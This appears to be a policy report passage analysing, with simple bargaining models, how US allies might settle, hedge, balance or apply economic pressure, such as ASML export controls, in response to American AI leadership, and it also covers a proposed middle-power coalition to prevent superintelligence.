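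Officials in Washington don't share a single estimate either. According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, both superpowers are divided internally, and three views compete over what it would mean to win the AI race. An official who expects lasting dominance will offer allies little. But Stanford FSI describes the American lead as a "narrow—and likely diminishing—window" for shaping how AI spreads, and an official who shares that view has a reason to settle soon and offer more. Allies would benefit from finding out which view their counterpart holds.

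### Keeping options open in four futures

A single probability of "the shift" doesn't distinguish how fast the best AI systems improve from how much better they are than cheap alternatives. In an article published by the Carnegie Endowment in October 2026, Winter-Levy and colleagues combine the speed of progress with this advantage, the frontier premium, to get four scenarios. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, the laboratories block distillation, and American export controls preserve a lead in chips. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict access. The table places the other three scenarios by what their names suggest, and its last column applies the settle-or-wait calculation to each.

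| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | What it implies for an ally's timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Waiting is most dangerous, and warnings are short |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Access is worth paying for, but there is time to bargain |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | A deal with the leader adds little, but slow adoption costs a lot |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | There is little reason to hurry |

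The speed of progress and the size of the premium are linked, and this can change the ally's decision. As Winter-Levy and colleagues point out, progress that depends on huge amounts of computing power may be fast and also favour whoever has the most of it. Suppose an ally thinks fast progress and a large premium each have a 50% chance. If the two were unrelated, Chokepoint World would have a 25% chance, and the ally should wait. If fast progress brought a large premium nine times out of ten, the chance would be 45%, above the 40% threshold, and the ally should settle early.

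The Carnegie article recommends that governments preserve their options, gather information and protect themselves against the most dangerous futures when the right choice is unclear. It especially recommends a strong position at a chokepoint in the supply chain, which would be valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable in the worst ones. Chatham House similarly advises countries with existing industrial strengths to become indispensable in one area instead of competing in all of them.

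Keeping options open differs from simply waiting because it costs money. Suppose the ally spends 5 on a product that the leader will need later, which raises what the ally would get after a shift from 10 to 30. This strategy is worth 55(1 − *p*) + 25*p* = 55 − 30*p*. It is better than simply waiting when *p* is above 0.25, but worse than settling when *p* is above 0.5. Between those values, the ally should turn down the offer of 40 and invest.

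Leicht would probably find this too comfortable. He thinks the time for easy improvements has passed, and that allies need leaders who will accept hard trade-offs in foreign policy to keep their access to AI. A government that underestimates the pace of change will also overestimate how long it can keep its options open. If it puts the chance of a shift at 20% when the true figure is 70%, it will wait, which is worth 25 on average, when settling would have given it 40. A government that makes the opposite mistake, believing the chance is 70% when it is 20%, will settle for 40 when waiting was worth 50 on average.

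The two positions are closer than they seem, because Winter-Levy and colleagues also warn against waiting for certainty. They cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicle infrastructure in the 2010s, both of which had to be made before anyone knew how much they would be worth. These successes were chosen in hindsight, and a fair count would include the countries whose large investments failed. But they show that some options are open only to those who invest early.

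### Steps that are hard to reverse

If a one-year contract for AI services turns out to be a mistake, an ally can let it lapse, and most of what it learned in the meantime will still be useful. A decision about where to put a data centre is much harder to reverse. Once a government has committed land and a large part of a region's electricity to a site, it can't move the building, and the company that paid for it will expect the power for decades. Selling a promising AI company to a foreign buyer is equally hard to undo.

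Doing nothing can be just as hard to reverse as settling early. Leicht observes that an advanced economy had roughly enough electricity, grid capacity and processors to keep up with AI use in 2024, but may not in 2028. Governments control much of what is needed to expand these resources. He also fears that countries that fail to secure American supplies in time will turn to China when the need becomes obvious, and accept long dependence in return for quick help, as some did with Chinese loans for roads and ports.

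A government can often split such a decision into a cheap early part and an expensive later one. Suppose a grid connection takes four years and costs 2, the data centre then takes one more year and costs 18, and the government expects to know in three years whether it needs the data centre. If it waits until then to start, the data centre opens in year eight. If it orders the connection now, the data centre can open three years earlier, in year five. The government can offer the connection to a factory if it turns out not to need the data centre.

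Adopting AI is harder to divide in this way. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That seems sound in all four scenarios, since a ministry has to use even a slow-moving technology to benefit from it. But adoption creates dependence, which could lower, from 10 to 5, what the ally would get after a shift. That would lower the threshold for settling from 0.4 to about 0.36.

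The ally can also make settling easier to reverse. Suppose it accepts the 40 but keeps a right to leave, and could still get 50 by leaving if no shift comes, which is less than the original 60 because it has lost time. Settling is then worth 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 50 − 10*p*, which is better than waiting once *p* exceeds 0.25. The ally doesn't need the leader's goodwill to leave, because it would leave only if it had kept its strength. A clause that forbids it to join rival projects, like the one in the draft American letter on Pax Silica, could remove this right and raise the threshold back to 0.4.

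## Can allies press a friendly leader without force?

An ally that dislikes both the leader's offer and the risk of waiting can try to change how the leader rises. This non-military preventive pressure differs from an ordinary trade dispute in its aim. If Canada taxes American software in response to a US tariff on Canadian steel, it wants the tariff removed. If it taxes American AI services until American developers place a copy of their best model under Canadian control, it is trying to set a condition on the growth of American power. The two taxes could be identical, so an observer has to distinguish them by what the leader must do to have them lifted.

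### What allies could withhold

Chatham House names geographic position, market access and energy among the assets that a middle power can trade for investment and technology when it aligns with a superpower. An ally could also withhold these assets to apply pressure. The judgements in the table are mostly inferences, because there is no clear case of an ally using these instruments to slow American AI.

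| Instrument | Who controls it | How soon it hurts the leader | Cost to the ally | How the leader can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding chip-making machines, servicing or materials | National governments, through export licences | Months for materials, a year or more for machines | Lost sales, and fewer chips for its own buyers | Stockpile, cut off components, move production home |
| Closing the market or regulating it | The EU for its members, national governments elsewhere | Months to years, since new rules take time | Slower adoption of AI | Impose tariffs, sell the computing power to others |
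| Taxes and government purchasing | Finance ministries and public buyers | From the next budget or contract | Higher prices or weaker systems | Impose tariffs, pass on the tax |
| Refusing sites and electricity | National and local governments | One to several years | Lost investment, and no data centres to bargain with later | Build at home or in the Gulf |
| Joint diplomatic conditions | Foreign ministries, acting together | At once, if they can agree | Strained defence ties | Offer one member a separate deal |

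Most of these measures would cost the leader money without slowing it much. If allies refused enough sites to cut the computation in the leader's largest training runs by 5%, and it then kept growing about 4.5-fold a year, the leader would fall about 12 days behind schedule. Even halving that computation would delay the leader by only five and a half months. Lowering the growth rate would slow the leader far more. If growth fell from 4.5-fold to threefold a year, the leader would have 56% less computation after two years than it otherwise would, and the shortfall would keep growing.

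A tax on AI services is unlikely to lower the leader's growth rate. To do that, allies would probably have to restrict the supply of chips. Market rules are better suited to setting conditions, since a developer may grant equal access rather than lose all its customers in Europe.

### ASML and the limits of a monopoly

The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's best processors. But in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, Casteels (2026) doubts that Europe could use this monopoly against Washington.

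An embargo would be difficult partly because it would hurt many others besides the United States. ASML's largest customer is the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so to slow American AI the Dutch would have to stop supplying Taiwanese factories, which would also hurt European chip buyers. Less than 1% of ASML's revenue of over €32 billion in 2025 came from Europe, so the company couldn't make up the lost sales there. guywj adds in *The Limits of Leverage* that ASML sells a small number of machines in a few markets, so cutting off even one market would damage its business.

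Washington can also restrict ASML's exports. An ASML division in San Diego builds the light source for its chip-making machines, and the US Foreign Direct Product Rule lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology or software. The rule could defeat Forethought's suggested threat to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States if Washington withholds frontier AI.

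The export rule can block a sale but can't force one, so it would not stop the Netherlands from refusing to supply the factories that make American chips. Washington could respond by withholding the light source, but then ASML couldn't build new EUV machines for anyone, and American AI would slow down too. The Netherlands therefore holds a real chokepoint, but it has no way to use it without doing itself more harm than it could bear because, as Casteels argues, the Dutch rely on American markets and components far more than Washington relies on Dutch consent. Washington can also bring in unrelated matters. The Institute for European Policymaking's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* reports that Washington made its support for Ukraine part of the talks over ASML's exports to China.

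The Dutch government has imposed most of its restrictions on ASML's exports under American pressure. In 2019 it withdrew a licence to ship the most advanced machines to China after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House. In 2023 it also restricted some of the less advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. That October Washington began restricting two older models on its own because they contained American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models in September 2024, with rules that copied the American wording on lithography, according to the Croatian news site tportal (*Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*). Dutch companies did get one change to the American rules. The institute notes that Washington's October 2022 controls left out etching technology, much of it American, until those companies complained.

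The Dutch government has recently begun to resist. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If they didn't, the US would apply its own rule to any machine with even one American component. ASML earns about a third of its revenue in China, and its finance chief expects a full servicing ban to reduce total revenue by 14 to 15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper whose government has an interest in the dispute. This is still a trade dispute, because the Dutch want to keep selling to China and are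 not trying to slow American AI.

The dispute gives some idea of how quickly a ban would work. IO+ reports that Chinese factories would produce a growing share of faulty chips within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining their machines. It also reports that two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. American chipmakers and their suppliers could presumably stockpile too if they expected a Dutch ban.

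Replacing ASML would take much longer. Former ASML engineers in China completed a prototype EUV machine in 2025, but most experts think a working one could still be a decade away, according to Mint's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*. The United States would start ahead of China because it already makes the light source. Mint adds that some European officials and executives fear Washington is pushing ASML to move business to America. A Dutch threat would give Washington another reason to push.

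Washington can pressure the Dutch government separately from the rest of the EU because EU law leaves export controls to national governments. The Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* recommends coordinating these decisions at EU level, agreeing in advance on retaliatory measures and their triggers, and creating a solidarity fund for companies that lose sales. If American retaliation cost Dutch firms 30 units, a fund to which all 27 members contributed equally would reduce the Dutch share to about 1 unit. However, a fund can't replace American support for Ukraine.

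Features and Targets' *Challenges to Chokepoints* points out that governments are investing in chokepoints without much evidence that a middle power can use one to change a superpower's decisions. China has shown that a large state can use one against Europe. Some chips made in Europe go to China for cutting and packaging, and Beijing gained leverage over European carmakers by temporarily restricting exports of these chips, according to Encompass' *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond*. But China doesn't depend on Europe for its defence the way the Netherlands depends on the United States.

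### What research on sanctions suggests

Economic pressure can sometimes replace war. McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, show that a declining state can use sanctions to smooth a shift in power that would otherwise lead it to attack. The two-period model, though simpler than theirs, illustrates this. When A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2, acting at once is worth 1.5 to A and peace is worth at most 1.3. Suppose sanctions reduce each side's payoff by 0.05, but A's chance then falls only to 0.5. If A makes tomorrow's offer, peace is worth up to 1 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.55 to A, so a deal becomes possible. B can give A the 1.5 it needs and keep 0.4, more than the 0.3 it would get from a conflict.

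In McCormack and Pascoe's model, sanctions have to hurt both economies and shift military power towards the state that imposes them. According to Peace Science Digest's summary, *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, weak sanctions don't change the balance of power, while overly severe ones can make the target arm faster or attack before the sanctions take effect. One of the study's two cases is the American sanctions on Iran during its war with Iraq. Iran depended on Western spare parts, and by the end of the war only 12 of its original 500 helicopters could fly. An AI leader is unlikely to attack an ally over an embargo, but it might rush to finish its most powerful systems before the embargo took effect.

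McCormack and Pascoe also warn against calling sanctions a failure just because the state that imposed them ends up worse off than before. Suppose an ally presses the leader and its yearly share still falls from 30 to 20. If the share would have fallen to 10 without the pressure, the pressure doubled what the ally kept.

The same caution applies to concessions. Quah (2025) argues in *Negotiating an Inelastic US* that giving in to Washington has not softened its demands, although Japan has promised investment and spending worth 14% of its annual output and South Korea 26%. He may be right, but nobody knows what Washington would have demanded if Japan and South Korea had refused.

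McCormack and Pascoe model military containment of an adversary. For relations between friends, Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) is more useful. Drezner argues that adversaries impose sanctions often and rarely win concessions, while allies hesitate to use them but can win a good deal when they do. He explains this by the fact that adversaries expect more future disputes than allies do, and a government that expects many disputes worries that giving in now will weaken it in later ones. Suppose the leader would lose 20 by holding out, or 12 by conceding plus another 3 in each later dispute. If it expects two more disputes, it would lose 18 by conceding, so it gives in. If it expects four, it would lose 24, so it refuses.

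Allies may succeed partly because of which sanctions they choose to threaten. Drezner (1998) argues in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* that states expecting few conflicts threaten sanctions only when the measure would hurt them little and the target badly. Few American allies have such a measure, and a ban on ASML's machines isn't one. A power shift may also weaken the advantage of friendship. If the leader expects its allies to make a new demand at every stage of its rise, it has good reason to resist the first.

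The record of sanctions probably understates how well threats work. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) points out that targets who would rather concede than suffer sanctions can do so before they begin, so most successes should come at the threat stage. Many of the sanctions that states impose therefore follow threats that have already failed. Even so, sanctions lead to concessions between a third and a half of the time, according to the most generous academic estimate that Drezner (2021) could find for *The United States of Sanctions*.

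Adding partners may not improve these odds. Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* reports that repeated statistical tests have found either no link or a negative one between cooperation among the states imposing sanctions and the sanctions' success. This may be because governments look for partners mainly in the hardest cases.

### Soft balancing, or just disagreement?

Allies can also obstruct a stronger state without imposing sanctions. In 2005 the political scientist Robert Pape described *soft balancing*, in which states frustrate a superpower's policies without challenging it militarily. They do this through diplomacy, international institutions, economic measures and denying access to their territory. One example was Turkey's refusal to let American ground troops invade Iraq from its territory in 2003. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied the same year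 that domestic politics, regional security or disagreement with the policy itself could explain such behaviour, rather than a desire to limit American power.

Some allies also withheld help from the United States during its recent war with Iran. Spain closed its airspace to American aircraft involved in the strikes and denied them the use of shared bases, and Italy refused to refuel them. Britain blocked the use of its bases but gave way within a day, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Shortcomings of US Transactionalism*. These governments may simply have thought the war was a mistake, and none of them set conditions on American AI. Their refusals suggest that allies will sometimes deny Washington things of military value, though Britain's reversal suggests that a refusal may not last long.

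A commentary in The Spectator Australia argues that the more Washington coerces its allies, the more reason they have to combine against it. That seems plausible, but the allies would also have to agree on what to demand.

### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued for acting together in a speech quoted by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation: "When we negotiate bilaterally with a hegemon, we negotiate from weakness." Under the most ambitious proposal of this kind, middle powers would seek to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. They would press other states to accept limits and verification like those that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*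 (2025).

The agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, governments could sign without paying for an embargo too small to work or provoking a superpower. American allies would find the population condition harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together produce more than a quarter of world output at market exchange rates but have only about 9% of the world's people. They would need India, or several other large countries, to join.

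From that point, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. If a country outside the agreement pursued more dangerous research, members would jointly impose penalties fixed in advance, starting with tighter export controls and escalating to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The thresholds would be public, so the target would know what to expect. Its retaliation would fall on the whole coalition instead of one country. In extreme cases, members could also claim a right of self-defence, which goes beyond peaceful pressure.

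The hope behind the proposal is that the coalition would grow as the disadvantages of staying outside increased. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, and the last holdouts would have to follow. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that its own agreement could also work without worldwide membership if the coalition controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. Middle powers alone don't control all of these. They make much of the equipment, but American companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

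Economic pressure might come too late. If American or Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept enormous losses for a chance at lasting dominance. One of the drafters finds this objection reasonable but replies that economic measures could still slow the superpowers down while middle powers prepared to deter them militarily. Because that reply relies on military deterrence, it is of little use to an ally that wants to avoid force.

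Critics also expect Washington to press or reward members one at a time until some of them leave. The drafter concedes that the first version did not address this and suggests very heavy penalties for leaving, but relies mostly on members' conviction. A government that expected superintelligence to end its existence as a state, even in the best case, would be hard to bribe, because it would see no value in payments due after the power shift. A government with weaker motives could easily give way, and a country might lose its conviction after an election. In *Why Defection Undermines Coalition Against U.S. Economic Pressure*, Nagy argues that Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada could not coordinate even against recent American tariffs, because the country threatening them also guarantees their security.

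*Europe as Central Power* (Gros and Tocci, 2026) proposes a compact in which the EU and like-minded partners would support one another against economic coercion. The compact might make retaliation easier to bear, but it would not make the members agree on superintelligence. The more ambitious plan is based on the assumption that whoever automates AI research will gain a growing lead. An ally that expects followers to stay only a few months behind has much less reason to risk economic isolation from the United States, unless it fears that superintelligence would escape human control.

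### When pressure beats a deal

Suppose a large power shift is certain unless the ally can prevent it. As in the earlier example, the ally would get 40 by settling, 10 if the shift happened without a deal and 60 if it did not happen. Pressure costs 8 and prevents the shift with probability *s*. It is therefore worth

60*s* + 10(1 − *s*) − 8 = 2 + 50*s*,

which is better than settling only if *s* is above 0.76. Pressure that merely annoys the leader leaves the ally with 2. If the leader had offered only 15, the threshold would fall to 0.26. So an ally with a poor offer has the most reason to use pressure, but it may have received a poor offer precisely because it has little to withhold.

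Pressure that aims at a better deal is easier to justify. Suppose the ally demands terms worth 50 instead of the 40 it was offered, carrying out its threat would still cost it 8, and the leader gives in to the threat alone with probability *s*. If the leader refuses, the original offer remains open, so the ally ends up with 40 − 8 = 32. The expected value of making the demand is therefore 32 + 18*s*, which is better than accepting 40 if *s* is above 0.44. That threshold would be considerably higher if the leader withdrew its offer in anger.

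Pressure also has to work before the shift. If the shift is three years away and a servicing ban takes 18 months to reduce chip production, an ally that starts the ban now will then have 18 months to slow the leader or win a binding concession. If it starts two years from now, the shift will come before production falls. Chips already in data centres will keep working either way.

The Dutch may find it more practical to bargain with their cooperation on China than to embargo chipmakers that serve American firms. Casteels reports an argument by Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel that the Dutch have leverage because Washington needs their help to keep advanced lithography out of China. The Dutch government could make further help conditional on assured access to American models. That would hurt the Netherlands much less than an embargo, and Washington could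 easily meet the condition. But if the MATCH Act passed and Washington could enforce it effectively, it would need Dutch help much less.

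## When does the theory predict bandwagoning, hedging, balancing or pressure?

Pressure suits an ally whose help the leader still needs. Other allies have to decide whether to join the leader, build up strength against it or keep their options open. Political scientists argued about this choice long before AI, but mostly for states facing a possible enemy, so their answers need some adjustment when the powerful state is an ally.

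### How states choose sides

Walt (1988) argued in *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* that theories based only on each state's strength make faulty predictions about alliances. According to Schweller's (1994) summary in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Walt's own theory is that states respond to threats, either by balancing against the threatening state or by bandwagoning with it. A strong state seems more threatening if it is close by, well equipped to attack and apparently aggressive.

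One of Walt's reasons for expecting states to balance resembles a commitment problem. Walt (1985) wrote in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* that allying with the dominant power means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence", and that it is safer to join states that can't easily dominate their partners. According to Schweller, Walt studied alliances in the Middle East and Southwest Asia after the Second World War and found balancing far more common than bandwagoning. Walt expected bandwagoning to be somewhat more likely if a state was weak, had no credible allies or faced a war that one side had nearly won.

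Schweller objects that Walt looked only at states under threat and therefore missed those that join the stronger side for gain. Italy declared war on France in 1940 mainly to share the spoils, not to protect itself from Germany. In Schweller's view, states balance to avoid losing what they have and bandwagon to get something they want, so a leader attracts followers by promising rewards. This fits an ally's decision to buy American AI better than Walt's account does, since Japan would want the best models even if nobody threatened it. But rewards may not secure much loyalty. Walt found that economic and military aid alone had little effect on alliances in the Middle East.

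Many governments hedge instead of bandwagoning or balancing. In *Theorizing Hedging*, Kuik (2026) argues that states other than the great powers usually hedge under uncertainty, much as farmers and fund managers do. In an earlier article about Southeast Asian states and China, Kuik describes hedging as adopting two policies meant to counteract each other, one to increase the gains from a relationship and the other to limit the damage if it goes wrong. For example, a government might expand its trade with China while strengthening its defence ties with the United States.

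Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) find that scholars use conflicting definitions of hedging, which makes the concept less precise. Almost any foreign policy mixes cooperation with caution, so if every mixture counts as hedging, no behaviour could refute a prediction that a state will hedge. Lim and Cooper, in *Reassessing Hedging*, would therefore exclude activities that involve no sacrifice. They define hedging as sending signals that leave it unclear how far a state shares a great power's security interests. By that definition, hedging is much rarer than most scholars think, and many Asian states allied with the United States are balancing against China.

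This report defines hedging in AI as giving something up to keep ties and alternatives open. Lim and Cooper also require a hedging state to give something up, but they add that it must be ambiguous about which side it is on. Under the definition here, Canada could hedge by keeping a reserve of chips and a tested open model while being clear about which side it was on.

### Predictions from five variables

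*Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (Savic and Shirkey, 2017) connects this older debate to commitment problems. In its model, states balance only because a rising state can't commit to not misusing its strength. The model is about military balancing, and the cases are Europe in the 1930s and the South China Sea today. Applying the result to data centres and AI models is an inference. The predictions in the table are also inferences, drawn from the bargaining models.

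| Response | What the ally can lock in today | Its outside option | The power shift | The leader's promises | Other allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagoning | Little, or less than the leader will pay in advance | Worse than the leader's offer | Any size | Credible or paid in advance, unless the ally has no choice | Unlikely to act together |
| Hedging | Too little to justify a break | Usable and cheap to keep | Uncertain | Doubtful | Not essential |
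| Balancing | A lot, and it would last | Good enough to live on | Large, lasting and nearly certain | Not credible, and the leader can't pay enough in advance | Ready to commit money, unless the ally can manage alone |
| Pressure | Something the leader needs | Good enough to survive a dispute | Large, but slow enough to influence | Doubtful, but the leader could bind itself | Needed if the leader can replace any one of them |

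An ally bandwagons when the leader can offer enough to win its consent. As the two-period model showed, this is easy if the ally could secure little by breaking away, even if it distrusts the leader. A stronger ally may also bandwagon, for the reasons Schweller gives, but it needs a promise it believes or a large payment in advance. Savic and Shirkey similarly expect more bandwagoning from states that depend economically on the rising power and have no substitute for it. They expect less from states that belong to the same international organisations as other potential balancers, because those organisations help them coordinate.

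The theory predicts balancing only when the commitment problem is too large for the leader to solve with money. The ally then prefers what it can hold on its own to a share that will shrink. What it holds must also last, which a chip factory might do but a single AI model probably would not. Most allies would need partners to afford a lasting alternative.

Pressure and balancing affect the leader differently. Suppose AI is worth 100 to the leader in wealth and better medicine, and another 10 because it gives the leader a hold over its allies. Allies that build their own systems can take away the 10, but the leader would carry on for the 100. To change its mind, they would have to reduce the 100, for instance with a tax or an embargo. Savic and Shirkey make a similar argument about Iran. If it wanted its nuclear programme mainly for domestic reasons or its own security, neighbours who armed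 themselves would have done little to dissuade it, while sanctions might have. Balancing can therefore protect an ally even when it can't slow the leader down.

The table has no row for doing nothing, although governments often choose it. Savic and Shirkey say a state is "hiding" when it deliberately does not act on a threat it has recognised. They also find that states that intend to balance are more tempted to delay than to leave the balancing to another state. Britain and France, for example, delayed in the 1930s in the hope that rearmament would leave them better placed to confront Germany in 1940. A government that has neither signed a deal with the leader nor bought any chips might be hiding or putting off a decision. It might also not have noticed the problem, which Leicht argues is true of most middle powers.

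### Why hedging needs uncertainty and a cheap fallback

The basic two-period model never predicts hedging. Both sides know exactly how large the shift will be and when it will come, so an ally has nothing to insure against. The model also gives them only two options, dividing the prize or fighting over it.

Suppose relying entirely on the leader's AI is worth 50 to an ally if the leader keeps its promises and 10 if it breaks them. Building an independent system is worth 30 in either case. The ally could also hedge by using the leader's AI and spending 4 on a fallback that would raise the 10 to 30 if the leader broke its promises. Hedging is then worth 46 if the leader keeps its promises and 26 if it doesn't. An ally that knew what the leader would do would never hedge, because relying on the leader is better if it keeps its promises and independence is better if it doesn't.

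Let *q* be the chance that the leader breaks its promises. On average, relying on the leader is worth 50 − 40*q* and hedging is worth 46 − 20*q*. Hedging is better than relying on the leader if *q* is above 20%, and better than independence if *q* is below 80%. If the fallback cost 8, hedging would be best only if *q* were between 40% and 60%. If it cost more than 10, hedging would never be best.

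So hedging requires both uncertainty and a fallback that is easy to maintain. Gonzalez-Pujol (2024), in *Theorising the Hedging Strategy*, includes uncertainty about the future distribution of power in the definition of hedging. The difficulty of maintaining the fallback gets less attention, but it may explain why hedging sometimes goes badly. Korolev (2025), in *When Hedging Fails*, observes that hedging ended up harming some small and middle powers, even though scholars have widely regarded it as the best policy for such states. According to *After Hedging*, hedging has become harder to sustain for states caught between the United States and China since the COVID-19 pandemic. In the example, that would mean a fallback that is harder to maintain, which would narrow the range of odds at which hedging makes sense.

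An ally might also buy a fallback, such as a stock of chips, when nothing is uncertain, because a fallback it can use during negotiations (an inside option) improves its terms. An observer who saw only the chips couldn't tell whether the ally bought them for leverage or for insurance, so the purchase alone does not confirm that the ally is hedging.

### Two allies with the same offer

Suppose the leader offers two allies the same deal, worth 50 to each if the leader keeps its promises and 10 if it doesn't. One, the toolmaker, makes a machine that chip factories won't be able to replace for several years. The other, the customer, only buys AI.

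Building its own system would be worth 8 to the customer. Joining the leader would be worth 10 even if the leader were sure to break its promises, so the table predicts bandwagoning, or hedging if the customer can find a cheap fallback. For example, if the customer can spend 4 to keep open models ready, and they would be worth 18 to it after a broken promise, hedging is worth 46 if the leader keeps its promises and 14 if it breaks them. Hedging then beats simply joining if the chance of a broken promise is above one half.

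If the leader's systems pull further ahead, the same open models may be worth only 13 to the customer, because the customer's competitors abroad use something much better. If the leader then broke its promise, the customer would have 13 − 4 = 9 with the fallback, less than the 10 it would get without one, so it should stop paying for the fallback. A growing frontier premium can therefore lead a weak ally to switch from hedging to bandwagoning, even though the ally now has more to fear from the leader.

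The toolmaker could secure 35 by breaking with the leader, for example by selling its machines elsewhere and spending the money on its own computing. If it is sure that the leader will break its promises, joining is worth only 10, so it will want another 25 in advance. If it sees an even chance, joining is worth 30 on average and it will want only 5. When it needs 25, its threat to leave is believable because 35 is better than 10. The leader should agree to the 25 if it would lose 30 without the toolmaker, but refuse if it has stockpiled enough machines to reduce that loss to 20. If the leader refuses, the toolmaker will go its own way. The table therefore predicts that the toolmaker will apply pressure, followed by a front-loaded deal or by balancing.

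This depends on how the leader can retaliate. If the leader could cut the toolmaker's 35 to 9 by withholding components or defence cooperation, the toolmaker would be in much the same position as the customer. The Netherlands may be closer to that position than ASML's monopoly suggests.

The two allies might also work together. Suppose the customer would get 25 from a joint project if the toolmaker stayed and 5 if it left. If the customer could instead get a certain 10 from the leader, the project is worth joining if the customer thinks the toolmaker is more than 25% likely to stay. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that middle powers can gain influence through trusted partnerships that combine complementary strengths. These two allies have complementary strengths, but the leader has the most reason to make a separate offer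 to the toolmaker, because the project depends on it. The customer should consider this when estimating how likely the toolmaker is to stay.

### What writers on AI predict

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* summarizes a longer paper on how a race to superintelligence might unfold. In its forecast, middle powers can neither compete with the superpowers nor stop them on their own, so they may side with one and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the chosen superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a hugely destructive war. If the chances of these were 60%, 70% and 80%, the wager would succeed about a third of the time. Even if it succeeded, the middle power would have no recourse against a superpower that violated its sovereignty.

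Losing control of superintelligence would harm a country that had refused to choose a patron just as much as one that had chosen, and a world war might harm it nearly as much. These dangers are reasons to try to prevent superintelligence, as the follow-up proposal for a coalition of middle powers recommends, but not reasons to refuse a patron. An ally that can't prevent superintelligence should ask how likely its patron is to win and whether the winner would treat its followers better than everyone else.

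The wager matches the table's prediction for an ally with little to lock in. But *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* reaches it by assuming that access to AI decides almost everything and that the leader's advantage can only grow once AI has automated most AI research. Under those assumptions, no easy fallback would survive. If followers instead stay only a few months behind, the table predicts hedging for many of the same countries.

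Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies, three of which correspond roughly to rows in the table. Aligning with a superpower is bandwagoning, which Chatham House thinks can be the most rational choice for countries that face serious security threats or have limited technical capacity. Sharing resources with other middle powers is closer to balancing, and it works best if the members face common threats, trust each other and can enforce collective discipline. Hedging is the third match. The fourth strategy, specialising in one part of the supply chain, is a way of becoming the toolmaker, so in terms of the table it changes the ally's position before the ally chooses a response.

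Chatham House adds that hedging requires considerable expertise, which the table leaves out. A government must be able to make American, European and domestic systems work together and notice when it is becoming dependent on one supplier. Without that expertise, a ministry might pay for three systems and still be unable to stop using the first. Chatham House recommends hedging for countries such as Singapore and Japan, which have the expertise and, in its view, face no immediate threat to their existence. Japan relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies for computing while developing Japanese-language models for its public services. This counts as hedging if the Japanese models cost something and could serve as a fallback, but probably not by Lim and Cooper's definition, because it casts no doubt on Japan's alliance with the United States.

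*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran 2026) studies "technological swing states", middle powers with both technical capacity and room to manoeuvre between Washington and Beijing. South Korea delays and hedges. It makes over 60% of the world's memory chips, and more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, so siding fully with either power would be expensive and hard to undo. Singapore cooperates with different partners on different tasks. Its strengths are in software, data and standards, so its partnerships are easier to reverse than Korea's investments in factories. In the terms of the earlier example, Singapore's fallback is cheaper, so it should hedge across a wider range of odds.

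South Korea also resembles the toolmaker. After Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese plants. Tran attributes this partly to Washington's fear of pushing Seoul towards Beijing. But Washington could withdraw the waivers, and in mid-2025 it signalled that it might. Seoul had won a concession but not the advance payment or binding promise that the table suggests an ally should seek.

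India's strategy doesn't fit anywhere in the table. India tries to change what other countries think AI rules are for, as it did at the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi by shifting attention to development and inclusion. Tran doesn't claim that any of these governments consciously chose its strategy, and three selected cases can't test a general theory. Singapore and India are also not US treaty allies, so they have more freedom to deal with China than Britain or Japan has.

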